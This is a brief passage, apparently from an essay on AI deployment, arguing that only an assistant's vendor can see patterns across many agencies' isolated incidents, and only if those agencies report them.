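The agency also sees only its own cases. If 100 agencies use the same assistant and each has one odd incident, each may reasonably treat it as a one-off. The vendor is the only company that could see all 100 incidents, and it will see them only if the agencies report them.
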